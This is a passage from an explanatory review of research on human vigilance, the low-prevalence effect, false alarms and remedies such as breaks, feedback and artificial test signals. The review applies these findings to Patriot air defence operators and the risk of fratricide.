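Even with plenty of false alarms, a hit rate and a false-alarm rate are only two numbers. They cannot separate four possible changes: lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion, more lapses, and different guesses during lapses. McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, addressed this by varying the strength of the signal from item to item. If experimenters plot the share of items that people report against signal strength, they get an S-shaped psychometric curve. In simplified form, its equation is

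share reported = (1 − L) × Φ[(x − k) ÷ s] + L × g.

Here x is the strength of the signal, k is the observer's cut-off, and s is the amount of random error in the observer's judgement. L is the lapse rate, and g is how often the observer guesses "yes" during a lapse. Φ, the inverse of z, converts a point on a bell curve into the proportion of the area under the curve to the left of that point.

A stricter cut-off moves the curve towards stronger signals, and lower sensitivity makes it less steep. Lapses show most clearly at the top, where an observer who lapses on 10 per cent of items and never guesses "yes" will report only 90 per cent of even unmistakable signals. An observer who has only become stricter will still report nearly all of them.

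McCarley and Yamani compared the first and last blocks of a watch by 99 young adults. By the last block, the participants had become stricter about reporting a signal and lapsed more often, but they had also lost some sensitivity. Because the method was designed to avoid the false-alarm problem, this was evidence that the loss of sensitivity was real.

*Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate* (Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez, 2022) then applied the method to results from 553 people in Luna's study. Their test mixed several tasks. Usually they reported which way an arrow pointed while ignoring the arrows beside it, but sometimes they had to notice that the arrow had shifted slightly up or down. The reanalysis again found a changed criterion and more lapses, and the lapses explained the apparent loss of sensitivity in Luna's data.

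The reanalysis used data from a different task, so it did not overturn McCarley and Yamani's result. Román-Caballero and colleagues suggested that people in McCarley and Yamani's experiment had to remember a standard, and that their memory of it became less exact. If so, their perception could have stayed just as good. This recalls Raja Parasuraman's finding that sensitivity falls in fast tasks with a remembered standard.

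*Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* gave depletion theory a more favourable test, with 356 people working under conditions meant to produce a loss of sensitivity. A pair of small marks appeared in flickering visual noise 40 times a minute, and participants reported pairs that were farther apart than a set limit. The results were decisive evidence against a loss of sensitivity. Participants became stricter about what they reported, lapsed more often, and guessed "yes" less often during lapses. The experimenters also reanalysed an earlier study and concluded that its apparent loss of sensitivity came from fitting the wrong model. If a model leaves out guesses, for example, their effect on the ends of the fitted curve can appear as a change in its steepness.

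Several other experiments had similar results. Gyles, McCarley and Yamani (2023), in *Psychometric curves reveal changes in bias, lapse rate, and guess rate*, found changes in bias, lapses and guessing in groups of 102 and 192 people, but no strong evidence for or against a loss of sensitivity. Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*, reported a replication in which a stricter criterion and lapses explained most of the decline. In *Modeling the Vigilance Decrement in a Two-Boundary Signal Detection Task*, people judged whether a mark's position came from a narrow or a wide range, and the model again explained their missed signals by the criterion, lapses and guessing. McCarley and Yamani took part in much of this work, so the results are not fully independent. But Skinner and colleagues (2026), using a different method,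 also found a stricter criterion without a significant loss of sensitivity.

The watches in some of these experiments lasted only about 12 minutes, which a defender of depletion could say is too short to exhaust anyone. But Fraulini and colleagues themselves cite a 1983 experiment in which sensitivity fell within the first five minutes of a demanding watch. If depletion can act that fast, it should have appeared in at least some of the newer studies.

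*The vigilance decrement*, part of a Frontiers collection on new theories and methods in vigilance research, still finds it unjustified to rule out sensitivity losses altogether. It recommends classifying tasks again, as Parasuraman and Judi See did, but with methods that do not create false declines. Much of the field has yet to adopt such methods, and *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* notes that researchers still rely too heavily on hit rates, accuracy and simple response times. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (Robison, Flores and Rudd, August 2026) still describes the field as lacking a consensus.

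The evidence now favours explaining the decline by a stricter criterion for reporting signals and more frequent lapses, rather than by a general loss of sensitivity. This weakens the usual form of depletion theory, but it does not settle why people lapse, because observers who are tired, bored or no longer think the watch worthwhile could all show the same decline.

### What the theories imply for a console operator

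Marks and arrows have little in common with a screen of tracks. In *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, Gyles, Yamani and McCarley used a task somewhat closer to it, asking people to imagine that they were guarding a computer network. Every second and a half, participants saw four three-digit numbers and had to press a key if the numbers suggested an attack, which meant an average above 500. Single numbers varied so much that participants had to judge all four together. One set in five represented an attack, and the watch lasted 12 minutes.

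Between the first four minutes and the last four, the share of attacks that the 180 people in the analysis detected fell by only about one percentage point, and their false-alarm rate fell by slightly less. Yet they lapsed on 7 per cent of items at the end, up from 5 per cent at the start, and guessed "yes" in 56 per cent of lapses, down from 70 per cent. They also became more accurate at estimating the average when they were paying attention, perhaps through practice. This offset much of the harm from lapsing, so an operator's score can stay level while attention gets worse.

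If crews detect more after the Army shortens their watches, the improvement will not show which of these theories is right. Each could explain it, because shorter watches leave less time for exhaustion, boredom or doubts about whether the work is worth doing.

The theories disagree most clearly about whether to give operators more to do when little is happening. According to depletion theory, extra work uses up capacity that the operator needs for the display, whereas underload theories hold that it could keep the operator's mind on the job. Parasuraman's experiments on complacency suggest that adding unrelated tasks is risky, because people with other things to do missed more of the automation's failures. Jack Adams's participants, by contrast, stopped slowing down when they had to make simple decisions about the signals. Any extra work at an air defence console should therefore probably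 concern the tracks. For example, the operator could occasionally explain why the computer has classified one as hostile.

If the resource-control account is right, brief interruptions that remind operators what they are looking for may help. Opportunity-cost accounts point to making the watch more rewarding, which is harder to do. Hopstaken could promise people an earlier finish if they did well, but a commander can hardly do the same for operators who may not see a wrong classification for weeks.

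Lapses matter at any point in a watch. In the network experiment, people lapsed on one item in 20 during the first four minutes, so even very short watches would not prevent all lapses.

This is an argument for equipment that detects lapses as they happen. According to Sharpe and Tyndall, changes in pupil size can predict lapses. No single sensor is likely to detect every kind of lapse, since the cause may be a distraction, a moment of sleep or a daydream. A camera that detected only closed eyes would have missed most of the slowing in Thackray's radar experiment, where eye closure was not the main cause.

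An air defence system could in principle respond to a detected lapse by switching from automatic to semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only with the operator's approval. This would protect friendly aircraft while the operator was inattentive. But if the sensor was wrong, or the lapse came during a missile attack, the switch could delay an interception.

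## Rare targets and false alarms, 2005–2026

Shorter watches and lapse detectors would help operators whose attention fades, but they would do less to prevent misses caused by the rarity of targets. Even people who are fresh and can look for as long as they like miss a larger share of targets when those targets seldom appear.

### Missing what seldom appears

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures that somewhat resembled X-rays of luggage. When half of the pictures contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7 per cent of them. When only one picture in 100 did, they missed 30 per cent. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016), the main difference from the older vigilance experiments is that each picture stayed on the screen until the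 observer dismissed it. Unlike Norman Mackworth's participants, the volunteers could look away for two seconds without losing the chance to see a target.

An experiment with rare targets needs many pictures, so participants might miss more targets because they are tired. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff tested this by varying the order of the blocks. Participants searched 200 pictures of which 50 per cent contained tools, 200 of which 10 per cent did, and 1,000 of which 2 per cent did. Half of the participants began with the common targets and half with the rare ones. Those who could not correct their answers missed 10, 19 and 31 per cent of the tools respectively, and the order made no systematic difference. Tiredness could still have contributed to the misses, because the block with the rarest tools was five times as long as each of the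 others, although the program suggested a break after every 200 pictures.

In *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) used sessions of equal length. The team, which included researchers from a US Navy submarine laboratory, tested whether the low prevalence effect extends to moving displays like those of radar and sonar. For 24 minutes, participants looked for a T or an L among 24 drifting shapes, the rest of which resembled both letters. Other participants searched still displays. Across both kinds of display, people found 48 per cent of targets when targets appeared in 40 per cent of six-second periods, and 44 per cent when they appeared in 10 per cent.

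In a second experiment, the same people looked for both letters during one session, and one letter appeared four times as often as the other. They found 41 per cent of the common letter and 37 per cent of the rare one. Fatigue cannot easily explain this gap, because it would have affected both letters. The gap is small, but a target that appears in one period out of ten is not very rare. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* (2022) reports that people were also slower to find the rarer of two targets, which matters when a crew has only seconds to act.

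Newly trained airport screeners showed the effect too. In *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, Hopkin describes an experiment in which they searched five sets of bags. Forbidden objects were scarce in every set except the fourth. The screeners detected them better in that set, and some of the improvement lasted into the fifth. If detection had declined with time on task, they would have done worse in these later sets.

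Much rarer targets are difficult to study in a laboratory, so Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches from a mobile game about airport security. The game had 78 forbidden items, of which 30 appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found only 27 per cent of these, compared with 92 per cent of items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time. Part of this difference may arise because players had few chances to learn what the rarest items looked like.

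### Stricter judgements and shorter searches

In *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) proposed two reasons why observers miss targets more often when they are rare. Observers demand more evidence before they call an item a target, a stricter criterion that Baddeley and Colquhoun had found in 1969 with rows of discs. Observers also give up sooner on a picture that seems empty. In Wolfe and Van Wert's data, the criterion and the time people took to answer "no" changed with prevalence, but sensitivity (d′) did not.

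Eye movements can help separate these causes. In an earlier experiment that Becker and colleagues describe, targets appeared in a tenth of the pictures. Observers never looked directly at 76 per cent of the targets they missed, and looked at the rest without recognising them. Stopping the search too soon therefore seemed to be the larger problem, at least with still pictures.

But a radar picture never ends, so its operator cannot dismiss it and move on. Becker's moving display also lacked a "no" button, and the effect of rarity was about as large as on still displays. The team suggests that rarity makes people choosier about which items they examine closely. At an air defence console, this would mean that an operator never opens the data on a wrongly classified track, even if those data would have revealed the error.

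Fleck and Mitroff suggested, more reassuringly, that people who answer "no" hundreds of times get into a rhythm and may press "no" just before they realise they have seen a target. In their experiment, half of the participants could correct their previous answer. After corrections, this group missed 4 per cent of the most common targets and 10 per cent of the rarest, and Fleck and Mitroff concluded that the prevalence effect had disappeared. With only ten people in the group, however, a difference of that size could easily be real without being statistically significant. Fleck and Mitroff also thought that radiologists, who typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, were unlikely to make such hasty errors.

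Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested radiologists at work. Over nine months they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening, which raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3 to 1 per cent. The hospital's 14 radiologists missed 30 per cent of the added cancers. Later, six of them read the same 100 cases, half of which had cancer, in a session of about three hours and missed 12 per cent of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. The radiologists could take their time, so hasty key presses probably don't explain the misses.

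The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence, a weakness in the comparison that Evans and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that the radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. But a false alarm in the laboratory could not send a healthy woman for further tests, so the radiologists had reason to report doubtful cases more freely there. Their false-alarm rate was 27 per cent in the laboratory and 20 per cent in the clinic, a difference that was not statistically significant. Taken at face value, these percentages give a d′ of 1.8 in the laboratory and 1.4 in the clinic, so a stricter criterion may not be the whole explanation.

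*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), the largest synthesis so far, supports the criterion as the main cause of that effect. It combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Observers' criterion was about 1.8 standard deviations stricter when targets were rare than when they appeared about half the time, and sensitivity did not reliably differ. Expertise did not reliably change the size of the shift. The average shift is probably too high, because small studies tended to report larger effects. Fewer than half of the eligible results came with enough data to include, and few studies had tested prevalence below 1 per cent.

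The shift was larger when observers learned after each picture whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues suggest that observers expect targets less after being told repeatedly that there were none. Operators on a quiet watch get hardly any such feedback, so laboratory figures may overstate how strict they become about reporting a target. In two recent studies, one of road hazards and one of cancerous blood cells, rare targets made people stricter only when they received feedback. But Fleck and Mitroff found a large rise in misses without giving any feedback.

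Other conditions also weaken the effect. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy. Goodhew and Edwards (2024), in *Reduced low-prevalence visual search detriment with increasing age*, found a smaller effect in older adults. Rewards can also help, but in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* a target's frequency influenced people more than its value did. If that holds at a console, telling a crew how serious fratricide is will not fully make up for how rarely they see a wrong classification.

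### Why most alarms are false

An air defence computer alerts the crew when it classifies a track as a missile. For the computer, the signal is an enemy missile, and a false alarm is a friendly aircraft that it classifies as a missile. If enemy missiles are rare enough, most of its alarms will be false even if it hardly ever makes a mistake.

Bayes' rule gives the share of alarms that are real:

share real = pH ÷ [pH + (1 − p)F].

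Here p is the prevalence of missiles, H is the computer's hit rate and F is its false-alarm rate. The top of the fraction represents true alarms, and the bottom represents all alarms. When p is tiny, almost everything in the sky could set off a false alarm, so false alarms can outnumber true ones even if F is small and H is large.

Friendly flights vastly outnumbered enemy missiles during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Defense Science Board compared about 41,000 coalition sorties with nine ballistic missile attacks over 30 days. It called this a "4,000-to-1 friendly-to-enemy ratio", as Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports, though the figures give nearly 4,600 to one. The nine attacks include only the missiles that Patriot engaged. *Patriot hype patriot reality* (2003) cites an Army report that documented 23 Iraqi launches, which would make the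 ratio about 1,800 to one.

Suppose a computer detects 99 per cent of missiles and mislabels 0.1 per cent of friendly sorties.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **9 missiles** | about 9 | about 0 |
| **41,000 friendly sorties** | 41 | 40,959 |

Nine of about 50 alarms are real, or fewer than one in five. These rates are invented and are not Patriot's. A sortie could also involve no classifications or several. Some flights never came within range of a Patriot radar, while others passed through the coverage of several batteries, and the computer could reclassify a track each time the aircraft turned or descended. The number of opportunities for error could therefore have been well below or well above 41,000.

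A better hit rate would barely help, because the computer already finds nearly every missile. For nine alarms in ten to be real, it could raise only one false alarm in all 41,000 sorties. The same computer would look excellent in a heavy missile attack. With 100 missiles and 100 friendly aircraft, it would raise 99 true alarms and most likely no false ones. A crew that learned to trust it in such a battle, or in drills that imitated one, would be badly prepared for operations in which almost every aircraft is friendly.

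A second check can remove many of the false alarms. If checking each track's speed cleared nine in ten of the mislabelled aircraft and never cleared a missile, about four false alarms would remain beside the nine real ones. Airports also use a second check. The National Research Council's *Quantifying the Risk of False Alarms with Airport Screening of Checked Baggage* notes that machines raise many false alarms and that staff must inspect every suspect bag by hand. But staff have time to inspect a bag, and opening it gives them new evidence, which a matching report from a second Patriot battery does not.

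How rare the computer's errors are depends on whether the operator checks every friendly sortie or only the alarms. In the invented example, the computer mislabels one friendly sortie in 1,000, but four out of five of its missile alarms are wrong. An operator who examined only the alarms would find errors often and have good reason to doubt each alarm. Patriot crews in 2003 had instead learned to trust the alarms.

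### Crying wolf

People who hear many false alarms tend to respond to later alarms slowly or not at all. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect. In a 1995 experiment, James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton gave people another task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75 per cent were real. About nine in ten participants responded to a share of alarms roughly equal to the share that were real. This is the probability matching that A. Craig had proposed for long watches. The other participants responded to nearly all of the alarms or hardly any.

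Matching works badly for someone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. If a crew in the invented example fired on a random fifth of its alarms, it would engage about eight friendly aircraft and two of the nine missiles. Examining each alarm is better but takes time, which is one reason frequent false alarms can slow even careful operators' responses.

Frequent false alarms don't always lead working operators to ignore true ones. In 2009 Christopher Wickens and colleagues examined about 500 alerts that had warned American air traffic controllers of possible collisions. Nearly half were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that they ignored true alerts or responded to them later. The controllers were already watching the aircraft and had often acted before the alert sounded. False alarms probably do most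 harm when operators have little other information, like the Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado without seeing the wider air picture.

The Patriot commanders who held fire against 15 supposed missiles in 2003 were apparently right to distrust their alarms. But if one of the missiles had been real, the same distrust would have led them to hold fire against it too.

### Why one criterion cannot suit both errors

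An air defence crew may lose the site it is defending if it fails to recognise a real threat, and may kill friendly forces if it fires on a false alarm. Changing how much evidence the crew requires before firing makes one error less likely but the other more likely.

Under the formula given earlier for radar watches, the best criterion, β, depends heavily on how common missiles are relative to friendly aircraft. Suppose a mistaken engagement kills two aircrew, as it did in the Tornado, and a missed missile kills 28 people, as one did at Dhahran in 1991. With 4,600 friendly flights for every missile, the best β is about 330, so the crew should fire only if the evidence is at least 330 times as likely to come from a missile as from a friendly aircraft. If a raid then makes missiles and friendly aircraft equally common, the best β falls to about 0.07, and the crew should fire even when the evidence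 points fairly strongly to a friendly aircraft.

This calculation shows why a fixed rule fails, although no crew makes it and it reduces a terrible choice to a count of deaths. The right criterion can change more than a thousandfold when a raid begins, and the crew may judge the first few tracks before it knows that one has begun.

The Army's rules for Patriot's firing modes now depend on the type of target. According to the manual that Brookings cites, crews may engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, to reduce the risk of fratricide. They can choose either mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, but typically use automatic. Crews therefore get more time to think when a target is more likely to be friendly, while automatic mode saves time against the missiles that leave them the least time to respond. However, the rules depend on the system classifying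 the target correctly. Both aircraft that Patriot shot down in 2003 appeared on the screens as missiles, so the same errors today could put an aircraft under the rule for missiles.

Larry Lewis of the Center for Naval Analyses, a US research organisation, recommends "tactical patience", which means letting a possible threat come closer to identify it better. He wants machines to bear more of the risk so that forces can wait. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado. The case for waiting is strongest when only unmanned equipment is in danger. A Patriot battery has a crew and often protects a base or a city, so waiting shifts some of the risk from friendly pilots to people on the ground.

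## Remedies for long watches and how well they work

Holding fire while a track becomes easier to identify helps only if someone is still examining it when the new information arrives. Researchers have looked for ways to keep watchkeepers attentive since Norman Mackworth tested rest, feedback, a telephone call and benzedrine. Many of the later trials used students. Some of the best evidence from trained operators comes from airport baggage screeners, who also look for rare and dangerous objects, but in still pictures.

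### Rest and rotation

Mackworth's participants recovered after half an hour away from the clock, and two experiments in 1958 suggested that much shorter breaks also help. According to *The vigilance decrement*, Jenkins interrupted one group for 30 seconds every five minutes, which markedly reduced the fall in detections and the slowing of responses. McCormack interrupted a watch after 40 minutes, and responses became faster again, especially after a longer interruption.

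Ariga and Lleras (2011), in *Brief and rare mental "breaks" keep you focused*, proposed that a break need not be restful. People stop noticing a stimulus that never changes, and an unchanging goal might fade from the mind in the same way. Briefly doing something else would renew the goal. Participants did a repetitive visual task for about an hour while remembering some digits. Those who recalled the digits only at the end got steeply worse at the task, but those who broke off twice to recall them did not. The University of Illinois' *Give Me a Break* (2011) reports that the study had 84 participants in four groups, and that only the group that switched tasks kept up a steady performance.

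In *Rest is best*, Helton and Russell (2015) compared switching tasks with resting. Their 266 students watched for small ovals that appeared slightly further from the centre of the screen than usual. After almost two minutes, some rested for a similar time, some switched to watching for a letter, and some carried on. Afterwards, responses to the ovals had slowed by 18 milliseconds in the group that rested, 33 in the group that switched and 70 in the group that carried on. Sensitivity, measured by A′, rose slightly after rest and fell slightly in the other two groups. A′ can change when only the criterion has moved, but responses also slowed least after rest. In a second experiment with 521 students, some of whom did memory tasks during the interruption, rest was again best and carrying on was worst.

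These results are evidence against the idea that any change of task is enough. They do not come from an exact repetition of Ariga and Lleras's experiment, because the letter task was itself a watch and lasted much longer than recalling a few digits. The first experiment also took less than five minutes, so it provides little evidence about an hour at a console.

Helton and Russell's resting group knew from a countdown when the task would resume. People who do not know when a break will end have to keep watching for the end, so the break itself requires vigilance. An air defence operator who rests beside the console, ready to return at any moment, has this problem.

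Other research gives mixed support for short breaks. *Short Intervention during Sustained Attention Tasks Preserve Performance Without Reducing Mind-Wandering* tested rest and task switching during a task in which people press a key for every digit except one. People kept up their performance, but their minds still wandered. *Give me a break!*, a meta-analysis of pauses shorter than ten minutes, found that they reduced fatigue but did not significantly improve performance on cognitively demanding tasks. Longer pauses helped performance more. In *Modulating break types induces divergent low band EEG processes during post-break improvement*, a 15-minute rest made people faster immediately afterwards, but the benefit had gone by the end of the session. An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers found no recovery after a five-minute rest.

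Under European rules, airport screeners must take a ten-minute break or change to another job after inspecting X-ray images for 20 minutes. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) had professional screeners do an hour of simulated screening with or without these breaks. Performance did not decline in either group, but the screeners who took breaks felt less distress.

*Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) reports a four-month trial at an international airport. In it, 22 screeners could work for up to an hour at a time, while another 19 kept to about 20 minutes. The two groups detected 85.5 and 85.7 per cent of test items, respectively. In the longer sessions, detection fell with time only when screeners were inspecting images at a high rate. Similarly, a 2016 study by Meuter and Lacherez found that when screeners inspected more than 5.4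 images a minute, their hit rate fell from 94 per cent to 92 after 20 minutes and 87 after 30.

The screeners in the field trial could stop whenever they felt tired, and their sessions averaged only 35 minutes. The trial is therefore better evidence for letting trained people decide when to stop than for making them work a full hour. Differences between screeners also explained over five times as much of the variation in detection as time on task, workload, date and time of day combined, so selecting suitable screeners may matter more than how long they work between breaks.

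For air defence, the decline at high workload is the more worrying result, because a raid is the worst time to change operators. Rotation also needs enough trained people. *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (Drzymala, Graves and colleagues, 2019) describes a Patriot battery's control station with a crew of three, two supervising the weapon and one running communications. Operators in a theatre of war typically serve 12 to 24 hours at a time.

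Changing the operator every half-hour would mean 48 handovers a day at each seat. If each new operator needed five minutes to learn what the tracks had been doing, someone would be catching up for four hours a day. Overlapping the two operators for those five minutes would take still more staff. Johnson and McMenemy recommended limiting sentry duty to an hour or less. Hourly changes at a console would halve the number of handovers.

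Operators also need real rest when they are relieved. In a 1989 experiment described in *Vigilance and Target Detection*, people worked three 12-hour days in which they alternated four one-hour vigils with data entry. They became drowsier and more strained during each day and across the three days, most of all when the data entry was heavy. A crew member who leaves the screen to write reports may return hardly more rested.

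### Feedback and practice

Feedback can correct observers who miss signals and wrongly conclude that signals are very rare. It can also motivate them to keep trying. In August 2026 Robison, Flores and Rudd reported that periodic feedback reduced the decrement, and that the size of the reduction depended on people's cognitive ability.

When signals are very rare, however, feedback can make observers stricter about what they report as a signal, as Caruso and colleagues found in their synthesis. Feedback is more useful when it can cover at least some signals, which is easier to arrange in training than on a quiet shift.

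Practice with frequent signals improves later detection, even of rare signals, though the Cambridge unit found that it also produced more false alarms. It is less clear how closely the practice must resemble the job. In 1967 Earl Wiener argued that vigilance training was mainly general, so practice on one task might help with any other. Szalma (1997) describes a 1994 experiment by Becker, Warm and Dember that challenged this. They trained people with feedback on either a simultaneous task or a successive one, which requires remembering the standard for comparison. Training on the simultaneous task did not help with the successive one. Training on the successive task helped somewhat with the simultaneous one, but much less than training on the same kind of task did.

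Patriot operators who must judge from memory whether a track is moving like a missile should practise from memory too, even though a trainer that displayed the normal range of speeds would be easier to learn on.

### Artificial signals among real ones

Planting artificial signals makes signals less rare and lets supervisors give feedback on misses. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace the idea to at least 1964, when Donald Broadbent discussed it as a frequent suggestion for radar monitors and industrial inspectors. Mackie and colleagues tested planted signals and feedback in four sonar experiments. Detection improved, according to *Using sound to modulate attention*, a message on a hearing-research mailing list.

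Airports adopted the idea on a much larger scale. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration was introducing threat image projection, in which a computer adds pictures of guns and other weapons to X-ray images of passengers' bags. Officials hoped it would make screeners more diligent.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues describe threat image projection in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025). A computer adds a false threat to the images of 1 to 4 per cent of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether the computer added it. If it did, the screener inspects the image again without the false threat, because the bag might also contain a real one. If the computer did not add it, staff search the bag. The European Union requires more training for screeners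 who detect too few of the false threats.

Their analysis covered about 1.2 million false threats and 728 screeners over four years. Screeners who found more of the false threats also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. But a single screener's score was imprecise until it included enough items. About 100 gave a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70 per cent of the variation in scores came from real differences between screeners and the rest from chance. A standard formula predicts how reliability grows with the number of items, and it fitted the airport's data:

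new reliability = kr ÷ [1 + (k − 1)r].

Here r is the original reliability and k is how many times longer the test becomes. Reaching a reliability of 0.9, the level testers prefer for decisions about individuals, would take about 390 items. An air defence operator who received one artificial track an hour would reach 100 in nine 12-hour shifts and 390 in 33. Even 100 tracks would give commanders a record of how often operators notice a wrong classification, which they now lack. Analysts could also pool results from many operators to compare performance at the beginning and end of a watch.

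The airport results show that planted threats can measure screeners' performance, but not whether they improve it, because the analysis did not compare screeners who saw planted threats with screeners who did not. The mammogram study by Evans and colleagues is a reason for caution, because radiologists still missed many of the cancers planted among their normal cases.

Artificial signals must also look real. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) tested 83 professional screeners on 600 images from a working airport. About one image in six looked artificial, for instance because a bomb lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Screeners found these badly aligned threats more easily. Without these threats, the airport's miss rate would have been about 12.8 per cent instead of 11.7. The difference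 is small, but screeners who learn to look for flaws in the artificial images may overlook a real bomb.

The choice of artificial signal is critical on an air defence console, because simulated missiles would teach a crew to expect missiles and make it more likely to fire, which is dangerous when nearly everything in the sky is friendly. A more useful signal would be a simulated friendly aircraft mislabelled as a missile, where the operator should challenge the label.

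A crew might still mistake an artificial track for a real missile and fire, and an interceptor launched at a false track can hit a real aircraft, as Hawley believes happened to Nathan White. The system would therefore have to prevent any launch against an artificial track, even in automatic mode, without ever blocking a launch against a real one. The crew might also dismiss a real missile as another test. Airports avoid this because screeners press the same button for a real threat as for a test, and only then learn which it was. A console could do the same if the crew had to respond by checking the track's data rather than by firing. It would also have to stop inserting tracks at the first sign of a raid, because a screener can recheck a bag but a crew cannot recheck the sky.

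### Stronger signals and warning cues

Designers can also make the signals easier to notice. In a 1977 experiment by Corcoran and colleagues, people listened to pulses of sound that suddenly became louder halfway through the watch. Detections rose and stayed higher for the rest of the session, instead of declining as they usually do.

Giving the same signal to the eyes and ears together also works better than using either alone. Part of the benefit could come from having two chances to notice the signal. If people noticed 70 per cent of signals by eye and 70 per cent by ear, independently, they would notice 91 per cent by one or the other. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites experiments that found a larger benefit than this, which suggests that the brain combines the two sources. Canadian defence researchers have also tried touch. *Use of Vibrotactile Stimulation for Sustaining Attention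 of UAV Operators* (2014) describes a study of vibration as a way to keep drone operators attentive. The study still had another 102 participants to test, and the paper suggests trying stronger vibrations.

A tone for each track the computer classified as a missile would help a crew notice new tracks, but it would also sound for any friendly aircraft misclassified as one.

Operators use warning cues to know when or where to look, so a cue's value depends on how often it is right. In a 2003 experiment by Hitchcock and colleagues, people watched a simulated air traffic display for aircraft on a collision course. Detection held steady when an always-reliable cue announced each signal, declined when the cues were right 80 or 40 per cent of the time, and declined most without cues.

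A cue at an air defence console would have to warn of the computer's own errors. Suppose, using invented figures, that an operator without cues notices half of all wrong classifications. With cues, the operator catches 90 per cent of the errors that are flagged but only 30 per cent of the rest, because he or she has come to rely on the flags. If the cue comes from an independent source and flags 80 per cent of the errors, the operator will catch 78 per cent overall. If it comes from the same software that made the errors and flags only 10 per cent, the operator will catch 36 per cent, fewer than without cues. The cue must flag more than a third of the errors to improve on the operator working without it. A flag based on flight plans or another type of sensor is more likely to do so than a confidence score from the classifier that made the mistake.

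### Stimulants, sleep and brain stimulation

Caffeine blocks adenosine, a brain chemical that promotes sleepiness. Lieberman and colleagues (2002) gave caffeine or a placebo to 68 US Navy SEAL trainees who had barely slept for three days. Doses of 200 and 300 milligrams improved the trainees' vigilance and reaction times but not their marksmanship. The trainees were military personnel under severe stress, so the result is more relevant than most to a crew at war. However, because they were exhausted, the study does not show whether caffeine stops the vigilance decrement in rested people.

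Joel Warm and colleagues found in 1991 that brief whiffs of peppermint or a floral scent improved detection, though participants found the watch just as demanding and stressful. Operators can easily drink coffee at a console, and perhaps smell peppermint, but neither gives them new information about a track.

Sleep treats the cause of sleepiness. In a 1983 study by Rosa and colleagues, people who had been awake for 40 hours returned to their normal performance after four hours of sleep, and those awake for 64 hours did so after eight. Timing also matters, because people who slept their usual eight hours several hours earlier or later than normal became worse at detecting signals. A commander who moves an operator from days to nights should therefore not assume that eight hours of sleep in the morning will prevent a drop in performance.

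Brain stimulation is more experimental. In transcranial direct current stimulation, electrodes on the scalp pass a weak current through part of the brain to make its cells more or less ready to fire. Sharpe and Tyndall cite a 2014 study by Nelson and colleagues in which stimulation reduced the vigilance decrement. They also mention neurofeedback, in which people learn to control their attention using live measurements of their brain activity. A benefit in one laboratory session does not show that either method is safe or useful over repeated 12-hour shifts, and a method that needs a brain scanner is impractical in a Patriot van.

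### Monitoring the operator and handing work back

Sensors might allow crews to rest or get help when they need it instead of at fixed times. Researchers have measured changes in the pupil, eye movements and the speed of blood flow to the brain. Sharpe and Tyndall describe eye-tracking research in which experienced lifeguards kept a consistent scanning pattern throughout a watch, while novices came to look at fewer places for longer. A similar change in an air defence operator might be a sign that they have stopped scanning the screen or that they are examining one suspicious track.

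Lapse detectors can also give mostly false warnings, because lapses are rare. Suppose an operator is inattentive 5 per cent of the time, and a sensor detects 90 per cent of inattentive moments but also reacts to 10 per cent of attentive ones. Only about a third of its warnings would be correct. Operators might tolerate this if each warning were a small vibration, but they would be less likely to if each one changed the firing mode.

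Some hospitals use a simpler method that needs no sensor. Their software flags cases for a second look if staff handled them at times when attention tends to be poor. An air defence unit could require a second person to check classifications made in the early morning, if it had enough staff and there was time to check the track.

Adaptive automation goes further by returning work to the person. In 1996 Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tested this with the flight simulation that had earlier revealed complacency. All groups detected few automation failures during their first 40 minutes with the automated engine display. Some participants then monitored the engine by hand for ten minutes. After the automation resumed, they detected significantly more of its failures than people whose display had stayed automated throughout. Having everyone in a group take over at a set time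 worked about as well as having only the poor performers do so, so the method may not need a sensor either.

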